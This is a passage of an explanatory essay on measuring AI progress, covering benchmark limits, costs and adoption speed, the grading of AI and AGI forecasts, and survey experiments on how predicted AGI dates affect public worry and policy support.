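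Live Science adds that Astra achieved this with connecting software that OpenAI made for it, and scored 62.7% with the standard software. Even 62.7% was a huge rise in a few months, so it met Chollet's condition. But the organizers also said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the world. The two views are consistent, but Astra has now reached a result that people had announced as a warning of AGI, and it's still unsettled whether AGI has arrived.

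Faulty questions can make scores too low instead. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* describes Epoch AI's audit of a well-known mathematics benchmark. After the corrections, scores rose across the board, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Benchmarks are often more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how much of a subject any of them has mastered.

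### Tidy tasks and long work

Even a secret, error-free test may be easier than the job it represents. Epoch AI (2025) found that the tasks in OSWorld, a test of whether AI can operate a computer, were simple and that success often depended on interpreting ambiguous instructions. Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on an offline set of tasks from a later version of OSWorld, more than twice its score on the Remote Labor Index. The gap was wider for Fable 5.1, which scored 83.5% on the OSWorld tasks and 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index. Between the two models, the OSWorld score rose by only six points while the share of projects completed doubled, so anyone following only OSWorld would have missed most of the improvement.

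Reliability also becomes a problem in long work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. Its average on a single attempt must be between 62.5%, if it always gets the same questions right and the rest wrong, and 91%, if every question is equally hard (0.91⁵ is about 0.625). A company would much prefer the first case, because it could learn which questions to keep for people instead of having someone check every answer for random errors.

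Small error rates also matter more in longer jobs. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step job correctly only 36% of the time, unless it corrects its errors. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved time off without accounting for who would cover the shifts, and lost $62,000 in four months.

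The best counterexample is in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, which reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself and other helper agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop. So a task's length alone does not put it beyond current AI. The agents had a clear test of success, whether the operating system started, and they could test their code thousands of times along the way. The shop's AI had no such test for whether to approve a holiday, and would have learned of a mistake only weeks later.

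### Uneven ability

A single score also doesn't show how much AI's ability varies between fields. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of professional tasks, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 scored about 55–85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, 50–55% in business and law, and below 25% in education. The paper suggests that companies train their models much more on work close to coding than on specialized professional work. If so, the pattern could change quickly once companies buy or create training data for that specialized work.

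Uneven ability within a job may be harder to fix. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. This may help explain why two comparisons of Astra with Fable 5.2 disagree. Astra was 5.5 points ahead by OpenAI's figures on *Agents' Last Exam*, where the assignment is written down, but 17 points behind on Epoch's work, where staff judged the result against what they had hoped to get.

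Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing). His definition covers only intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and he points out that most jobs also include other tasks. If AI takes over 80% of an architect's tasks but can't visit the site or persuade the client, the firm still needs architects, though perhaps fewer.

### Cost

The price of AI work of equal quality varies greatly between models and is falling fast. TRT Haber reports that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on the Artificial Analysis index, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable cost $7.63. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra cost about 5% as much as Fable 5.2 on *Agents' Last Exam*. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the price of AI falls 13-fold each year.

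Mazeika and colleagues also track cost. They calculate how much cheaper all 240 projects would become if each went to the cheapest worker who could do it acceptably, human or AI. That calculation assumes that clients know in advance which projects the AI will get right. In practice they have to pay for the attempt, check it, and hire a person if it fails. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, the median in the index, while an AI attempt costs $10 and checking it takes $40 of the client's time. The average cost of trying the AI first is

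$10 + $40 + (chance of failure × $200)

| AI's success rate | Average cost of trying AI first |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $245 |
| 25% | $200 |
| 41.3% | $167 |
| 80% | $90 |

The client loses money by trying the AI if its success rate is below 25%. At these invented costs, Opus 5.5 would not be worth trying and Fable 5.2 would save 16%, so steady progress on a benchmark can lead to no adoption for years and then a sudden rush. A 13-fold fall in the AI's price would save the client only another $9, because most of the cost comes from checking and failures. The judges for the Remote Labor Index needed about 11 minutes per project, but they could compare the AI's work with a professional's finished version, which a client would not have.

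### Slow adoption or fast?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, argued in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They divide the process into stages similar to those of Sarma and colleagues and expect the later ones to take longest. Even with better models, companies still have to redesign jobs, retrain staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Adoption should be slowest where errors are dangerous, as in medicine.

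This argument can hold even if AI becomes more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every score in this section and still expect productivity to change little for years.

The case for fast adoption starts with how quickly people took up ChatGPT and Anthropic's coding tool. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. An office can also start using a better model the day it comes out, without the new wiring and rebuilt factories that electricity required. However, user numbers include people who ask one question a month, and part of Anthropic's spending goes on developing new models instead of serving customers.

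Evidence from the labor market is mixed so far. 虎嗅网 cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely than others to be adding staff. 虎嗅网 also reports that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. The survey result may mean that growing companies can afford more AI. The lower employment among young workers is consistent with companies keeping experienced workers and no longer hiring beginners, but the 19% figure depends on what employment would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

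Researchers could better test the two sides' claims by tracking how many projects clients give to people each year, and what they pay, in the kinds of work AI already does to a client's standard. In 2025, AI's successes on the Remote Labor Index were mostly in audio editing, image creation, report writing and interactive charts. More users or higher benchmark scores would not settle the dispute, because both sides expect them.

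If AI could reliably complete 90% of these projects at a tenth of the price, and clients were still hiring about as many freelancers five years later, that would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Freelance work has few regulations and no long contracts, so adoption should be easier there than almost anywhere else. For the same reason, a collapse in freelance work within a year would be only modest evidence for fast change across the economy. Stronger evidence would be fast adoption where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most resistance, for example if hospitals or banks let AI make important decisions without human approval within two or three years of its matching their staff, and productivity statistics rose as a result.

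## Checking AI forecasts against what happened

Nobody will know for years how fast AI changes the economy, but many shorter AI forecasts have already come true or failed. Researchers usually grade probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, which LEAP also uses for yes-or-no questions. A forecast of 80% earns one of two penalties:

- The event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
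- The event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Forecasts can be checked with the Brier score, which measures error, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the AI model GPT-4.5. The Institute's ForecastBench also has an index on which coin-flip guessing earns 50% and perfect foresight 100%, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, the economist Tim Harford gives superforecasters 68.9% and the best specialized AI forecasters 68.8%, both closer to guessing than to perfect foresight.

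### Why AGI forecasts have no score yet

AGI is a single event that, by most definitions, has not happened. Scoring the forecasts year by year does not help much, because the ranking of forecasters can reverse when AGI arrives. Suppose a skeptic gives AGI a 0% chance every year and a colleague gives it 10%. After nine years without AGI, the skeptic's squared errors add up to 0 and the colleague's to 0.09. If AGI arrives in the tenth year, the totals become 1 and 0.90.

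A list of failed AGI predictions is weak evidence that AGI is far away. Until AGI arrives, every prediction that it would arrive by a date now past has failed, so the list would look the same whether AGI were two years away or 200. For example, the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI, which he defined as a program that proves theorems as competently as he does, by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this prediction as false.

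### Todd's review

Forecasters can score predictions of nearer milestones, such as test results and company revenue. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and those who were too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies.

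Here are his main figures beside the original forecasts from the LEAP panel.

| Measure | What others expected | His own forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 75% by 2030 (experts), 50% by 2030 (public) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 14% in 2026 (experts) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
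| Share of work done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | 7% chance by December 2027 | September 2026 |

METR's 80% time horizon also reached the panel's year-end forecast of about three hours by May.

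The mathematics forecasts were the furthest off. Only 23% of the experts in Murphy and colleagues' panel expected AI to reach 90% on FrontierMath by 2030. Epoch AI's correction of faulty problems may explain some of the gap, but it can't explain the last row, on solving a Millennium Prize Problem. The researchers who gave the 2054 date answered in December 2024. A year earlier, the same survey series had put such a solution 27 years away, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The forecast therefore moved slightly later less than two years before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. LEAP's experts did better, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help by 2040.

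The programming result is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the set contained only 15 problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, more than double the experts' 14% forecast for 2026. That forecast amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd's 53% would be eight on a set of that size.

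The forecasters may have overestimated how fast AI's share of work would grow. LEAP told them that AI assisted with 2% of working hours in 2024, so a forecast of 4% meant that its use would double. Economists later revised the 2024 estimate to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from the same series, AI's share rose by about 40%, which is less than the panel forecast.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of a right answer. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next year will predict much too small a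 gain.

The review's main weakness is that Todd chose what to include after he knew the outcomes. Several of the measures also depend on how quickly AI was improving at mathematics and code, so they are not independent evidence. In three of Todd's five formal LEAP forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he had given, which is roughly what a careful forecaster should expect.

Selecting different forecasts gives nearly the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the loudest public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so selecting them reliably turns up hype, just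 as Todd's selection reliably turns up caution.

### Questions chosen before the answers

Tournaments avoid this problem because the organizers write the questions first. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known, and gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

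| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the Olympiad result is scored as a yes-or-no event, superforecasters get a penalty of 0.95 and experts get 0.84, which supports Todd's ranking of the two groups on AI. Across all 38 questions, however, the groups were about equally accurate. They also did not underestimate all technology, since both expected too much progress in climate technology. The median expert predicted that machines would remove 600,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 10,000 tons.

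A survey for 2025 produced better forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and an AI newsletter. Their median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, was 40%, and the actual top score was 40.7%. The median forecast was also almost exactly right on a test of machine-learning research, but it was seven points too high on a software test, 13 points too low on a computer-use test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Some respondents had an advantage because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% while the survey was open.

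These enthusiasts still badly underestimated revenue. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because tripling the correct figure would still have given $19.2 billion.

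They erred in the other direction on public opinion, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. An analysis for Open Philanthropy found a similar split in an earlier Metaculus tournament, whose forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The claim that forecasters underestimate AI therefore holds up well for benchmarks but is too broad as a general conclusion.

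### What company leaders predicted

Todd suggests that when the head of an AI company says something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That had not happened by the fall, although this depends partly on whose code and which lines are counted. Under Todd's rule, Amodei would have had until September 2026. The next month Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code, but "most" could mean 60% or 95%.

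Even a correct forecast of how much code AI will write would reveal little about AI's usefulness. In the fall of 2025, AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to the company's software, yet staff estimated that it made them only 20–40% faster.

The AI company leaders' most important predictions are still unresolved. Murphy and colleagues contrast their panel with company leaders who expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Amodei also gives a 90% chance that AI will match human cognition within ten years, according to Frontier Voices' *Predictions*. Todd's fairly favorable assessment of these leaders is therefore based on their smaller claims.

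Predictions about jobs have done worse than predictions about ability. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, predicted that AI would replace radiologists within about five years. Quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he now explains his mistake by saying that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked people and only read scans. He was partly right about the technology, since regulators have approved around a hundred AI systems for reading scans.

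The commentator Richard Hanania draws the same distinction for AI as a whole in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He argues that people who predicted fast improvement have been right, but that the predicted economic growth and job losses have yet to appear. Todd agrees about the economy so far, and points out that most forecasters, including him, did not expect large effects by now.

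### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in August 2026 and found that AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the predicted pace. In the 16 months since publication, AI had therefore advanced as far as the scenario predicted for its first 11 to 14 months. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

The range is wide because the result depends on what the team measures and how it combines the measurements. Suppose four measures are running at 130%, 90%, 80% and 20% of the predicted pace. Their mean is 80% and their median is 85%. Without the slowest measure, the mean rises to 100%.

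The actual measurements were just as uneven. In the scenario, the largest AI company earned at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual rate was around $65 billion. AI research had sped up far less than the scenario predicted, partly because the team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. The forecast for public attention to AI was the furthest off. The survey the team had chosen showed no increase, although the team thought people were plainly paying more attention and wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey.

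In February the same team had put the pace at about 65%. Some of the rise since then may come from changes in the grading, because in August the team dropped its predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power. It also left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data.

A single percentage also can't capture events that either happen or don't. The scenario's account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", matched events well. In its next part, China merges its AI projects and races to acquire chips, which has not happened. The grade so far covers only the scenario's gradual beginning. An accurate revenue forecast for 2026 is weak evidence for the scenario's most disputed claim, that AI will take over AI research and then improve at enormous speed.

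### Making a vague prediction testable

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, which Amodei has called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". That is vivid, but two people could look at the same AI in 2027 and disagree about whether it had arrived. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in the fall of 2025, turned the description into three tests. Powerful AI should be able to do:

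- virtually all AI research and development without human help
- virtually all the remote scientific work of almost any single company or laboratory, in most fields
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

The prediction fails if AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. Anthropic had given no probability, so Redwood Research read "we expect" as about 50% and put its own estimate at 6%. Anthropic's penalty will be 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives in time, and one result can't show that a 50% forecast was badly calibrated. Redwood is taking more of a risk, because its penalty will be 0.004 if powerful AI doesn't arrive in time but 0.88 if it does.

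Redwood Research also worked backwards to what should happen first if Anthropic was right, by compressing the *AI 2027* timeline to 60% of its length.

| Date | Expected milestone |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
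| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Observers can start checking these milestones long before July 2027, though even these results depend on how progress is measured. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in coding in April 2026, which would put the company ahead of schedule. Kokotajlo's August estimate was twofold, which would put the company well behind.

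The critic's own forecasts have also had mixed results. He relied on METR's long-run trend, which implied an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached that by May. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* had argued that the horizon was doubling about every three and a half months instead of every seven, and later measurements were closer to the commenter's figure. His 6% estimate therefore looks somewhat low in hindsight, although the three tests are far harder than a three-hour software task.

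Shane Legg's latest forecast is hard to check because it doesn't define what it predicts. In November 2026 Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, posted that "Minimal AGI" had a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The post gives a probability and a deadline, which is more than Anthropic gave. Frontier Voices explains that Legg has elsewhere used the term for AI that reliably handles everyday thinking, but that leaves open which tasks count, how reliable the AI has to be and who decides. If the best model of December 2027 writes excellent legal briefs but sometimes miscounts the chairs in a photograph, Legg and a skeptic could each say they had been right.

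### Is AGI always 20 years away?

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the old joke that AI is always about 20 years away against 95 past predictions. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted AI 15 to 25 years ahead, which gives the joke some basis, though not all predictions fell in that range. Sarma and colleagues quote Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

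Recent forecasts do not fit the claim that AGI is always 20 years away. If they did, the predicted date would move one year later every year. Instead, the wait implied by the Metaculus median fell from 50 years in 2020 to seven in early 2026. The wait in the AI Impacts surveys has also fallen sharply, and its latest value of 18 years is close to 20 only because the wait had fallen to about that level by the time of the survey.

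Predicting something 20 years ahead is reasonable if the forecaster doesn't keep moving the date. Since 2009, Legg has kept his forecast at even odds of AGI by 2028. That date was 19 years away when he started and is now very close. He may turn out to be wrong.

### From next year's benchmarks to AGI

So far, the people who are best at short-term questions do not agree about AGI. If they did, their agreement would be useful evidence. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks to humanity. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about how much those scores matter.

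Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 AI Impacts survey against events in 2023 and judged the researchers' overall sense of pace "just right", although they had placed six milestones too early and six too late. This suggests another reason for caution about AGI dates. A group that correctly predicts the average speed of progress can still be wrong about the order in which abilities arrive, and the date of AGI depends on the last one.

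Two simple formulas also beat the typical participant in the 2022 tournament. One extended the current trend, and the other assumed nothing would change. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suited both formulas. Neither is much use for predicting when a trend will break, which is the main point of disagreement about AGI.

A better test will come in 2030, when the tournament's next questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the superforecasters' penalty will be 0.98 and the experts' 0.83. If he hasn't, both will be below 0.01. One question that depends on one person's judgment isn't enough to rank the two groups, but the full set will show whether people who forecast well over two or three years also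 forecast well over eight.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

An AGI forecast, unlike a weather forecast, can affect the outcome it predicts. Sarma and colleagues compare it with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers began to plan around it because they expected their competitors to keep up, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A prediction of AGI by 2030 could likewise attract the money and researchers that make AGI possible by then.

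A forecast could also help prevent what it predicts. The *AI 2027* forecasters want governments to slow AI down, and if their warning worked, their forecast would miss its date. A simple score would count that miss as an error, but the forecast now assumes no deliberate slowdown, so it would not be tested if one happened.

A grader also can't easily correct for a forecast's influence on events. The same prediction may encourage investors to spend more and lawmakers to impose limits, and nobody can know what would have happened without it. Harford observes that forecasts are often attempts to shape the future, and Anthropic made its prediction in a document recommending government policy. That doesn't make the prediction insincere, but it gives readers more reason to ask for a probability, a definition and milestones they can check before the deadline.

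## Experiments that told people when AI would arrive

A forecast can attract investors or prompt regulation only if it changes what people believe or do. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (*The Journal of Politics*, 2025), the political scientists Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested whether the date in an AI forecast has this effect.

A survey experiment in March 2024 randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text about experts who predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Each group's text gave a different year for the arrival of this "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group, the control, got no date.

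All participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and rated their confidence in those estimates. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies. Menon and Zhang drew on a psychological theory that distant events feel more abstract than near ones. This theory suggests that the 2026 forecast should have been the most alarming.

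Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, those people were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their support for retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) was almost the same. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), readers expected automation a little sooner, and only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. The university also writes that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which contradicts the paper's abstract.

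### Was 2060 easier to believe?

Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found a forecast of 2060 more credible than a claim of imminent disruption, but this is a guess, because they did not ask anyone how credible the forecast was.

There may be nothing to explain. A result can be significant for one group and not for another even when the two groups are almost the same. Suppose each group had 610 people and the survey simply asked whether they were worried. These invented answers would produce the published pattern:

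| Group | Worried | Difference from control | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50% | | |
| 2026 | 55% | 5 points | No |
| 2030 | 55% | 5 points | No |
| 2060 | 56% | 6 points | Yes |
| All three forecasts combined | 55.3% | 5.3 points | Yes |

With groups of this size, a difference has to reach about 5.6 points to be statistically significant. The difference for the 2060 group just reaches that threshold and those for the other two groups fall just short, but the one-point gap between the 2060 and 2026 groups is far too small to be significant. To show that the later date worried people more, researchers would have to compare the 2060 group directly with the 2026 group.

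If the difference is real, credibility could still be the reason. Surveys from around that time give some idea of what people would have believed, but their results differ widely. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that American adults surveyed in 2023 gave a median of two years until the first AGI and five years until human-level AI, so 2026 would hardly have sounded early to them. But people could also answer "already" or "never", so the medians probably describe only those who gave a number. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedes between June and October 2024. Most expected AGI never to come, and only 12% expected it within ten years. They had to decide whether each development would happen at all before they said when, which makes "never" an easy answer.

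Someone can also believe that AGI will exist in two years without believing that it will replace nurses by then. Menon and Zhang's texts predicted job losses, so the 2026 version could have seemed far-fetched even to people who expected AGI soon.

Another difficulty with the credibility explanation is that a believable forecast of 2060 should alarm only people who had expected AI to take their jobs later or never, and should reassure someone who had expected it in 2040. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) describes an experiment in the United States and Germany in which scientific information about automation made people less worried about it, and the response depended on their prior beliefs. Menon and Zhang asked people for their own dates only after showing them the text, so they could not separate those whom 2060 should have alarmed from those whom it should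 have reassured.

In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a master's student at Oxford measured the credibility of three articles on how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The student randomly assigned participants to read one of the articles or to a control group. One article focused on the dangers, one emphasized promising work to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. Readers found the fearful article less credible, which reduced its effect, but it still raised their sense of risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

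Credibility also depends on who is listening. The consultancy Engagious tested a message telling people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that liberals found this message fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Menon and Zhang could test their explanation by attributing the same predicted date to different experts and asking readers how much they trusted each one.

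### Why more worry did not mean more support for policy

Zhang had already run three experiments on automation and politics. In those, too, making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019).

The 2024 result rules out a large change in opinion but not a small one, such as a three-point rise in support, which would matter in a close vote. If the policy questions had been yes-or-no questions, the experiment would have failed to detect a real rise of that size about three times in four, even with all the forecast groups combined. Questions with more answer options can be somewhat more sensitive.

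Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, report that workers' perceived chance of losing their own job to automation has a causal effect on their policy preferences. This need not conflict with Menon and Zhang's result, because a forecast has to change beliefs before those beliefs can affect policy preferences. Suppose a text raises a reader's estimate of her chance of losing her job by four percentage points, and every ten-point increase in that estimate adds three points to support for retraining. Support then rises by only 1.2 points. Menon and Zhang hardly changed people's expected dates, so they had little chance of changing opinions that depend on those dates.

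All three of the Oxford student's articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because it convinced more of them that regulation would work, though the differences between the articles were not significant. The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Both policies addressed the danger people had just read about. Retraining or a basic income may have seemed a less obvious answer to a prediction that AI would replace both teachers and software engineers, since it is unclear what they would retrain for.

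The student warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each emotional tone, so some other feature of the articles could have caused the differences it found.

Many people may favor regulation without being worried. Engagious found that its respondents supported six policies, including a compulsory "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

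### One text in 2024, many forecasts by 2026

When Menon and Zhang ran their experiment in March 2024, ChatGPT had been out for 16 months and company leaders' predictions were already in the news, so even the control group had probably heard several AI forecasts. The experiment therefore measured the effect of hearing one more. It didn't measure the effect of all the earlier forecasts, or what hundreds more would do.

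Small effects can add up or fade away. Suppose each forecast adds one point to a reader's worry on a 100-point scale, which is too little for most surveys to detect. If she reads one every two weeks and nothing fades, she is 26 points more worried after a year. If half of the accumulated effect wears off between readings, her worry never rises by more than two points. An experiment that shows people a single text would give the same result in both cases. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that their survey could not track how individuals' views change over time.

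Public opinion has changed since then. In June 2026, 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while the share who expected little difference fell from 14% to 10%, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026). McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that concern among young adults has kept rising. Forecasts may have contributed to these changes, but so may layoffs, news reports and people's own experience with AI, and a poll can't separate these causes.

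The dates also mean something different now. Someone who read in March 2024 that AI would replace nurses and teachers by 2026 has since seen 2026 pass with both still at work. That could make a forecast of 2027 easier to dismiss. But the same person has also seen AI improve a great deal, which could make the forecast easier to believe. The 2024 data can't show which effect is stronger.

An average can also hide strong reactions. If a forecast frightened one reader in 20 and slightly reassured the others, the group's mean would hardly change. This is one reason a small average effect on worry about jobs is weak evidence about anxiety, which Menon and Zhang were not trying to measure.

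Researchers have since begun larger or more ambitious experiments. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) questioned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI has not become a strongly polarizing political issue. They also examined what people know about AI and how they think it will affect the economy. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), a registered plan for an experiment in June 2026, assigns people at random to one of three video conditions. The researchers planned to ask for opinions and also record whether people opted into training, which would be better evidence of concern than a rating on a scale. *Anticipating AI*, registered in February 2026, concerns how beliefs about AI progress affect decisions about learning. Its researchers are keeping most of the design secret until they finish so that participants can't discover it.

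To measure the effect of repeated exposure, researchers would have to send forecasts to a random half of a panel for several months and survey everyone during that time. The other half would still see forecasts in the news.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics have long argued that warnings of extinction from AI draw attention away from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three experiments run between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain.

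Participants read five headlines with short introductions on one topic, either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

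The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. The second and third experiments gave these changes, on scales from 1 to 10:

| Rating of present harms | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
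| How much they would matter | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| How likely they are | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Only the fall of 0.42 looks like distraction. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and at the usual 5% threshold about three or four would appear significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, the fall narrowly missed significance (p = .051). The fall did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 people. The two results average to a drop of about 0.16 points, so any such distraction is probably slight.

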